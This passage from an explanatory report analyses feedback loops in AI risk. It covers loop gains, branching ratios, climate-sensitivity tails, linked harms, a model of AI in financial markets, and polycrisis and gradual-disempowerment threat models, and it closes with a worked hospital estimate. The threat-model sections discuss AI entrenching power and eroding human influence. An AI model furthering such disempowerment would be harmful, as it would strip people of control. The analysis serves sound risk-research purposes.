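| Estimated loop gain | Range at 52% uncertainty | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.12 to 0.36 | 1.13 to 1.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.38 to 1.22 | 1.6 to growth without limit |

The links must also match in the quantities and people they cover. A trial may measure clicks when the next link starts from publishers' income, or the effect on students when the next link concerns people who write for the web. The length of the study matters too, because an effect measured over several years may already include feedback. In the example with x and y, a push of 1 to x eventually raises y by 0.33, and using 0.33 for the link instead of 0.3 would count part of the loop twice. If the true links were 0.9, the same mistake would give an estimate of 4.7 for each.

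Small trials can miss effects that appear only when everyone adopts AI. Suppose 100 investors independently misjudge a share's value by about 10 dollars each. Their errors mostly cancel, so their average estimate is wrong by about 1 dollar. An AI system then reduces each investor's error to 8 dollars, but everyone who uses it makes the same error. A trial with a few investors would correctly find that the system makes them more accurate, but if all 100 used it, their average estimate would be wrong by 8 dollars.

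*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* models how market efficiency changes as traders adopt language models. The language models bring more information into prices but also lead traders to make the same mistakes, so efficiency first rises with adoption and then falls. In the paper's data, prices took longer to reflect information during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that AI use was still making markets more efficient on balance.

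Researchers can measure some of these effects by randomising access for whole schools, towns or professions. They then have far fewer units to compare, and even a whole town is too small to affect the price of chips or the text on the web.

### Branching ratios

Some methods need only one series. Self-exciting event models, or Hawkes processes, describe events that make further events more likely, as earthquakes set off aftershocks. The event rate is a background rate plus a fading contribution from each earlier event. The branching ratio, n, is the average number of events that each event triggers directly.

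This ratio, n, is a loop gain, so each background event leads on average to 1/(1 − n) events in total, including itself. Fitting the model gives an estimate of n based on how events bunch together. Over periods long enough for the follow-on events to finish, the variance of the counts divided by their mean is about 1/(1 − n)². If posts repeating a false AI answer average 20 a month with a variance of 80 (invented figures), the variance divided by the mean is 4 and n is 0.5, which would mean that earlier posts triggered half of all posts.

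The method gives misleading results when something else causes the bunching. Suppose nobody responds to anyone else's posts, but AI product launches make the monthly rate alternate between 10 and 30. The mean is still 20, but the variance is about 20 + 100 = 120. The variance-to-mean ratio is therefore 6, which implies a branching ratio of 0.59 even though there is no loop. Researchers can add known launches to the background rate, but they can't allow for causes they haven't identified.

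Missing data causes the opposite error, making the estimate of n too low. If researchers see only a random half of the posts in the first case, the ratio falls from 4 to 2.5 and the estimate of n falls from 0.5 to 0.37.

### Slower recovery as a warning

A system near a tipping point usually recovers from small shocks more slowly. Suppose a fraction r of any shock remains after one month. In a set of linked loops, r is the dominant eigenvalue, and shocks stop dying out when r reaches 1.

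| r | Months for a disturbance to halve | Variance, if each month's shock has a variance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

Researchers can therefore check whether each month's value becomes more like the last and whether the swings become larger. For example, they could track contributions to an online forum to see whether activity takes longer to recover after each setback.

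Both signs can appear without a tipping point. The swings grow if the shocks become larger, and successive months look more alike if the shocks last longer or the series contains a trend. A system can also pass a tipping point without warning if a single large shock pushes it past that point or conditions change too fast for the slowdown to show.

The method also requires long records. An estimate of r from 50 months of data, roughly the time since ChatGPT's release, has a standard error of about 0.06 to 0.08 when r is between 0.8 and 0.9. An analyst comparing two successive records of that length could barely distinguish an r of 0.8 from an r of 0.9.

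A feedback loop is harder to identify in AI research. In Burtsev's model, the rate at which an extra improvement fades falls smoothly through zero as the reproduction number rises past 1. Suppose the improvement would halve in about eight months without feedback, and AI's help takes six months to arrive (both figures are invented). With a reproduction number of 0.5, the improvement halves in just under two years, and with 0.9 it takes about ten years. AI research would change beyond recognition before anyone could measure such slow fading.

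### What data are missing

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could measure and, in their view, feasibly publish. They think the largest gaps are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the laboratories, how research spending is split between inputs, and how much AI contributes to research. Burtsev adds the share of AI's help that carries over to the next system, the length of the development cycle, and how improvements spread between laboratories. He had to choose illustrative values for the strength of feedback because nobody has measured it directly.

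| Missing data | What they would settle |
|---|---|
| computing power used to train models since 2024 | whether algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold or tenfold a year |
| research spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers | how fast research effort grows, and so the return on it |
| randomised trials of newer against older models in research | whether one more ECI point raises research productivity by the 15 per cent needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
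| progress by teams with different amounts of staff and computing power | whether a shortage of experiments would hold back AI researchers |
| gains from better algorithms at several sizes of training run | whether such algorithms still help when computing power stops growing |
| how the cost of raising money responds to capability | how strong the loop through investors is |
| AI use by task, linked to firms' output | how much output rises with capability |
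| share of AI's research gains that reaches the next system | how much of the potential feedback is lost in testing and review |
| time before an improvement speeds up research | how fast a loop above the threshold would grow |
| spread of improvements between laboratories | whether the laboratories amplify progress together when none would alone |

How research spending is split between AI coding and other work could change the current estimate considerably. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They do not know what AI coding costs relative to other research, so their calibration assumes that research effort triples each year. If AI coding made up 5 per cent of research spending (an invented share) and grew at that pace, effort would grow about 4.5-fold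 a year. The return to research would then be about 0.73 instead of 1, and the threshold would rise from 15 to about 21 per cent per ECI point.

The best way to learn whether staff and computing power can replace each other is to give research teams random amounts of both, but this is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

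Testing for feedback through the information environment requires different data. Developers could publish how much AI text remains in their training data after filtering, and train two otherwise identical models, one with that text and one without. Comparing them would show how much the text now helps or harms performance. To test the human-knowledge loop, researchers could randomise access to AI across whole online communities and measure both how many posts members write and how much new information they contribute.

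A laboratory could also test a whole research loop on a small scale by giving some teams an older AI model and others a newer one, with the same staff and computing power. Each team would build a small successor to its model, and the successors would then do the research for a second round. The laboratory could then see whether the newer model's advantage had grown or shrunk. With enough teams to average out luck, this would measure the loop's gain directly, although it would miss improvements that come from other laboratories.

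## How feedback changes an estimate of risk

Until someone measures the gain (g) of these loops directly, anyone estimating a risk from AI has to use a range of gains. The multiplier 1/(1 − g) makes the resulting range of risk estimates lopsided. Evenly spaced gains of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give multipliers of 1.33, 2 and 4. For a hypothetical harm that would cost $100 million without feedback, the central forecast is $200 million, the low end is about $133 million and the high end is $400 million.

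Uncertainty about the gain also raises the average multiplier. If the three gains are equally likely, their average is 0.5, which gives a multiplier of 2, but the average of the three multipliers is 2.44. Anyone who puts only a best guess of the gain into the formula will therefore understate the average harm.

### The long tail in climate forecasts

Climate scientists have long debated this effect. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, examined why the range of forecasts for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide had hardly narrowed in 30 years. Without feedback, the doubling would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C, but changes in clouds, ice and other parts of the climate add to that warming. Studies of climate models put the total loop gain at about 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

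If the estimate of the feedback gain follows a symmetric bell curve, the resulting estimate of warming is strongly skewed towards high values. Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, give a median of 3.4°C, with a 5 per cent chance of less than 2.1°C and the same chance of more than 8.6°C. That range is four times as wide above the median as below it.

A small error in the gain changes the multiplier by roughly the error times the square of the multiplier. An error of 0.05 changes a multiplier of 1.33 by about 0.09, but a multiplier of 3 by about 0.45. Roe and Baker point out that errors in weak feedbacks matter as much as errors of the same size in strong ones, because the multiplier depends only on the total gain.

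Roe and Baker concluded that better measurements would do little to narrow the forecast. Hannart (2009) replied that, on the same assumptions, narrowing the range for the feedbacks narrows the forecast almost in proportion. Both claims can be right because they concern different parts of the curve. With the gain centred on 0.65, halving its standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 narrows the middle half of the forecasts from 2.5–5.6°C to 2.9–4.2°C. The chance of more than 8°C falls from 16 to 2 per cent, but the chance of 4.5 to 8°C stays at about 18 per cent. Better measurements of an AI loop could likewise rule out the most extreme outcomes long before they rule out less extreme but still bad ones.

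### What limits do to the tail

The formula assumes that the gain stays the same however far the system moves. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, objected that the long tail depends on this assumption. If the response is even slightly nonlinear, the total stays finite at a gain of 1.

The same correction works for any loop. Suppose the gain starts at g and falls by c for every unit of total change, T. Then

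T = 1 + (g − cT)T.

Solving this for T with two invented values of c gives:

| Starting gain | No limit | Weak limit (c = 0.01) | Stronger limit (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.53 |
| 0.75 | 4.00 | 3.51 | 2.15 |
| 1 | no finite total | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, accepted the algebra but denied that it matters for the climate. In published climate models the bend is small, and in several it goes the other way and lengthens the tail. Roe and Armour found that the largest bend in those models would reduce the ratio of the upper part of the range to the lower from 4.0 to 2.8. Removing the asymmetry would take a bend 20 times as large.

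In their *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment*, Zaliapin and Ghil (2011) argued that these estimates leave out further terms and assume that the bend is constant over several degrees of warming. They added that the tail also requires a broad, symmetric spread in the gain, which Roe and Baker had assumed.

For the climate, Roe and Baker have the better argument, because they can compare their curve with thousands of model runs. Nobody has comparable estimates for AI, so the size of c is unknown. The numbers of users, chips and readers are all finite, so limits exist, but a distant limit hardly shortens the tail.

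Bending can also create dangers that a straight-line model leaves out. In Zaliapin and Ghil's simple climate model, the Earth has two stable states, today's climate and a frozen one, and a small disturbance near a tipping point can have a very large effect. Roe and Baker see little evidence that such tipping points are a practical concern for the global climate in the foreseeable future. But several of the models of shared knowledge and skill described earlier do have tipping points, so we can't assume that a limit always lowers the estimated risk from AI.

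A forecast for a particular year also has a shorter tail than a forecast of the final level, because stronger feedback takes longer to have its full effect. Roe and Armour note that very high warming, if it happened, would take the longest to develop. Similarly, after five trips round a loop, a gain of 0.5 has produced 1.97 of its eventual 2, but a gain of 0.9 has produced only 4.7 of its eventual 10.

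### What independence hides

Links between harms affect how often they happen together. Two harms that each have a probability of 10 per cent coincide 1 per cent of the time if they are independent. If the first raises the probability of the second to 40 per cent, they coincide 4 per cent of the time.

Suppose two harms are each given a probability of 10 per cent, and the first would raise the probability of the second to 40 per cent. The chance that at least one happens depends on what the second 10 per cent means. If it is the overall probability of the second harm, the probability when the first doesn't happen must be only 6.7 per cent, and the chance of at least one falls to 16 per cent, from 19 per cent if the harms were independent. If it is the probability when the first doesn't happen, the overall probability of the second rises to 13 per cent and the chance of at least one stays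 at 19 per cent. Surveys that ask about each risk separately, like the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, don't specify which is meant.

Whether the link matters for the expected cost depends on how the damage combines. In the next table, each harm has an overall probability of 10 per cent and costs 1 unit when it happens alone:

| | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| exactly one harm happens | 18% | 12% |
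| both happen | 1% | 4% |
| expected cost if both together cost 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| expected cost if both together cost 10 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

If the damage from the two harms simply adds up, the link between them doesn't change the expected total. But the link nearly doubles that total if the harms are much more damaging together than apart, for instance because a cyberattack disables the hospitals that an epidemic has filled.

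### A model of AI in financial markets

Financial markets are a natural place to study linked failures, because many firms can make the same mistake on the same day. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model investors who choose between AI and human judgement. Their model has three channels:

- Algorithmic herding means that AI systems trained on similar data make similar errors, so their users buy and sell together.
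- Performative prediction means that a forecast helps to bring about what it forecasts. If AI traders wrongly expect a company to do badly, they sell its shares. The lower price can make it harder for the company to borrow, which reduces its true value, and AI systems retrained on the new data become more pessimistic.
- Cognitive dependency means that people who rely on AI gradually lose the skill to judge investments themselves.

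The herding and prediction channels form a loop whose gain is

r = φ × ρ × β / λ,

where φ is the share of investors who use AI, ρ measures how similar their errors are, β is the fraction of a pricing error that passes into the company's true value, and λ is the price impact, or how far an order of a given size moves the price. The risk multiplier is 1/(1 − r), the same formula as for any other loop. If errors are unrelated or prices never affect true values, r is zero and the multiplier is 1.

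In the model, λ falls as adoption rises, because the firms that set prices can partly predict orders that resemble one another. This makes r grow faster than adoption. The direction of this effect is doubtful, because Meng and Chen define λ as the inverse of market depth. A lower λ therefore means a deeper market, in which orders move prices less. That would normally weaken a loop that runs through prices, but their formula has it strengthen the loop.

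Fund managers risk their jobs if they differ from their peers and do worse, so each manager who adopts AI increases the pressure on the rest. Above a certain level of pressure, the low-adoption state disappears and adoption jumps. While most managers use AI, their own judgement gets worse, and this cognitive dependency makes working without AI less attractive. The market therefore recovers at a lower level of adoption than the one at which it tipped, and the gap widens the longer AI dominates.

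Meng and Chen claim to prove that models of this type have no such gap unless skills decay. This is hard to reconcile with another of their results, that two levels of adoption can be stable under the same conditions even without skill loss. If both are stable, the market's level of adoption depends on its history, and adoption should fall back at a lower pressure than the one at which it jumped. Skill loss would then widen a gap that already exists.

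The theory, the estimates and the simulations in the paper deserve different amounts of trust:

| Result | Basis |
|---|---|
| gain rises faster than adoption | derived from the model's pricing rule |
| recovery point lies below the tipping point | derived, assuming that skills decay |
| φ = 0.70, ρ = 0.60, β = 0.28 | indirect estimates from market data |
| multiplier between 1.18 and 1.54 | calculated from those estimates |
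| about 8 years to reach high adoption, over 15 to reverse it | simulation |

With a multiplier of 1.18 to 1.54, a shock that would otherwise cost investors 10 per cent costs them 11.8 to 15.4 per cent. The product of the three estimates is about 0.12, so the multiplier falls in this range only if λ is between about 0.34 and 0.78.

Each estimate is indirect. Meng and Chen infer ρ from returns, which differ 36 per cent less between pairs of AI-using institutions than between other pairs. They infer β from how long prices stay away from estimates of true value, but acknowledge that this could also reflect investors learning sensibly over time. The figure for φ comes from a trend towards similar portfolios, which index investing could also cause.

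That trend is real but small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between two large managers' portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the following six years. This period ends just as ChatGPT appeared, so the data provide almost no evidence about language models. The paper's minute-by-minute figures for market crashes come from the model, because the authors had no access to the trading data. The multiplier is therefore best read as an illustration of what moderate feedback would do.

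### Could smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, extends the idea of linked failures from one market to a whole society. He argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, and that these harms will interact and do much more damage together than separately. The combined damage, he argues, will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. This path to catastrophe requires no single disaster and, at the outset, no AI system trying to take over.

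Bales supports the second claim mainly by arguing that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with the others. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust governments and hospitals, as Covid did. Wealthy people can shield themselves from the damage and lose interest in preventing it, and disinformation can stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

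An invented example shows how much this mechanism could matter. Suppose five harms each have a probability of 10 per cent. If they are independent, all five happen together once in 100,000 cases. Now suppose institutions have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and each harm has a probability of 55 per cent if they fail and 5 per cent if they don't. The overall probability of each harm is still 10 per cent, but all five now happen together in about 1 case in 200. Somebody who looked only at the separate probabilities would miss this increase.

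The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has the numbers needed to support the word "much" in the second claim. Bales observes that feedback loops between harms are most worrying when the extra damage shrinks slowly, or not at all, from one round to the next. This corresponds to a gain close to 1. At a gain of 0.3, the loop increases the damage by 43 per cent, which is serious but unlikely to turn manageable problems into a catastrophe.

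The third claim, that the damage would last, is the weakest, because even enormous damage is usually temporary. Bales calls it speculative but offers reasons why the damage might last. Rulers or companies with the best AI could use it to keep their power. Competition could also push firms and governments to hand over more decisions to AI, because any group that stopped would lose out to the others. Both are arguments for hysteresis, and they would fail if people could agree to limit AI or if human control gave a group a competitive advantage.

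Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk is closely related to Bales's. Bales describes it as a more abstract analysis of interacting systems, illustrated with a deliberately speculative picture of the world in 2040. Kasirzadeh and Bales both argue from possible mechanisms without measuring how strong those mechanisms are, so their accounts support each other less than independent evidence would.

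Kulveit and colleagues (2025) emphasise what they call gradual disempowerment. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) summarises this as a loss of people's collective influence as AI takes over work in the economy, culture and government. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them, and AI could reduce that dependence while everything appears to work well. Because this could happen without a series of disasters, a count of incidents would be a poor test of the argument.

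In their working draft of March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues try to identify where institutions would fail. They describe government as a loop in which citizens make demands, institutions process them, and citizens react to the results. AI could weaken each stage. For example, officials may treat a well-written public comment as a sign that its author cares about the issue, but such comments become a less useful sign when anybody can produce them in seconds. This can happen even if every comment comes from a real citizen and breaks no rule.

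The paper argues that all seven problems it describes are already visible to some degree. Its opening example is a set of AI-generated phone calls that imitated President Biden and reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire in January 2024. The calls show that this kind of attack is cheap, but not that institutions have become worse at responding to it, which is the claim that matters for feedback.

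The main objection to all these arguments is that they include only the interactions that make things worse. Bales concedes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that also reduces other harms, and that AI could make governments more capable. He sets both possibilities aside because he wants to explore how things could go badly wrong. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise accept that cheaper communication might make new kinds of democratic institution possible. Leaving out such effects is reasonable when the aim is to show that a danger deserves study, but estimating the probability of that danger requires including them.

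### Responses that push back

Balancing loops matter most when reinforcing loops are strong. On its own, a balancing gain between −0.15 and −0.65 gives a multiplier between 0.87 and 0.61, a fairly narrow range. Combined with a reinforcing gain of 0.9, the same range of balancing gains gives a multiplier between 4 and 1.33. An estimator who studies only how AI harms grow, and guesses how people respond, may therefore be neglecting the most important number, the balancing gain.

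Harm can also weaken the response to it, as Bales and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear. Suppose a reinforcing loop has a gain of 0.6 and public institutions respond with a gain of −0.5 (both numbers are invented). The total gain is 0.1 and the multiplier is 1.11. If overloaded institutions respond half as strongly, the total gain rises to 0.35 and the multiplier to 1.54. With no response the multiplier would be 2.5, so even the halved response prevents most of the damage the loop would add.

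Regulation is slow because harm has to pass through many steps before it changes the law, as modelling of an AI pause showed. It can also backfire. In a simulation by Meng and Chen, a cap on how far investors could rely on AI reduced market volatility by 26 per cent, but rules that slowed trading made matters worse because fast AI traders withdrew and slower ones could not replace them. Whether a regulatory feedback loop reduces or increases risk therefore depends on the rule as well as on the will to regulate.

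Users who lose trust in AI can respond much faster than a legislature. In the simulation of 300 firms described earlier, losses caused panic and discouraged adoption. But people can only react to errors they notice, and participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiments underestimated the influence of a biased algorithm. Distrust also doesn't help if people stop relying on AI but adopt one another's errors instead, which can destabilise Bos and Bosi's network.

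Data filtering weakens a link in the training-data loop, but a fixed filter is not a balancing loop, because it doesn't respond to the amount of AI text. If it removes 80 per cent of AI pages and no human ones, a crawl that is 24 per cent AI becomes about 6 per cent AI. If AI's share of the crawl doubles to 48 per cent, its share after filtering more than doubles, to about 16 per cent. The filter becomes part of a balancing loop if developers filter harder in response to more AI text or worse results.

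Developers can also stop their own work. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after incidents involving their own systems. These pauses are evidence of a balancing response inside the companies. Forecasts that assume the fastest feasible development leave out this response. The pauses do not show how strong it is, because that depends on what the companies changed before they resumed.

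A pause lowers a risk more if it also slows the risk's later growth. Suppose a risk grows by 10 per cent a month and a company pauses for two months, during which the risk stays constant. A year after the start of the pause, the risk is 17 per cent lower than it would have been, but it is growing as fast as before. If the company also uses the pause to add safeguards that cut the growth rate to 5 per cent a month afterwards, the risk is 48 per cent lower and the gap keeps widening. The benefit would be smaller if rivals carried on, or if chips accumulated during the pause and allowed faster training later.

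Pauses, distrust and regulation mainly follow visible failures. They are probably better at limiting cyberattacks or crashes than at limiting a slow loss of skill, shared knowledge or human influence, which may never cause an incident that makes anybody stop.

### A procedure for an estimator

An estimator can include feedback without a large simulation. Suppose a hospital group expects a new AI system to cause 10 serious incidents a year, before accounting for feedback. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the figure of 10 is treated as certain for simplicity.

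Start by listing the loops, and look as hard for balancing ones as for reinforcing ones. For each loop, write down every link, its sign and its delay. The hospital group finds three:

| Loop | Lowest gain | Central gain | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| staff lose practice and miss more of the AI's errors | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| errors enter patient records used to train the next version | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
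| staff and regulators respond to incidents | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The next step is to put bounds on the gains, using experiments where they exist and saying which figures are judgements. These three loops all return to the number of incidents, so their gains add up to a central total of 0.35. The total probably lies between about 0.08 and 0.62 if the errors in the three estimates are independent, but it could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.8 if all three could be wrong in the same direction. Simple addition can mislead when loops share links or affect several quantities, and those cases need the joint test with a matrix.

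If the range for the total gain reaches 1, the formula gives no finite upper limit. The analyst should then report the probability of crossing 1 separately, because an average over the whole range would hide it, and say whether crossing 1 means that the harm itself grows or only that its growth rate rises.

The next step is to add limits by working out what would run out or change as the harm grew, how many times the loop could repeat within the forecast period, and whether there is a tipping point. The hospital group assumes that the total gain falls by 0.05 for every 10 incidents, because managers would restrict the system if it caused too many. The group must check that the third loop doesn't already include this response, to avoid counting it twice.

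Forecasters who cover several harms should estimate how likely each one is if another has happened and if it has not. They should also consider whether a common cause, such as a shared AI supplier or an overstretched regulator, could bring about several at once.

Finally, report the forecast with and without feedback, and with and without the limit:

| Incidents a year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
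| no feedback | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| feedback, independent errors | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| feedback, independent errors, with limit | 10 | 14 | 21 |
| feedback, all errors in the same direction | 9 | 15 | 50 |
| feedback, all errors in the same direction, with limit | 9 | 14 | 29 |

The forecast reaches its highest figure, 50, only if every estimate is wrong in the same direction and no limit applies. Switching off one loop at a time also shows how much the forecast depends on each. Without the response from staff and regulators, the central forecast before any limit rises from 15 to 22 incidents a year, so the hospital group should check whether its staff report and act on the AI's mistakes.
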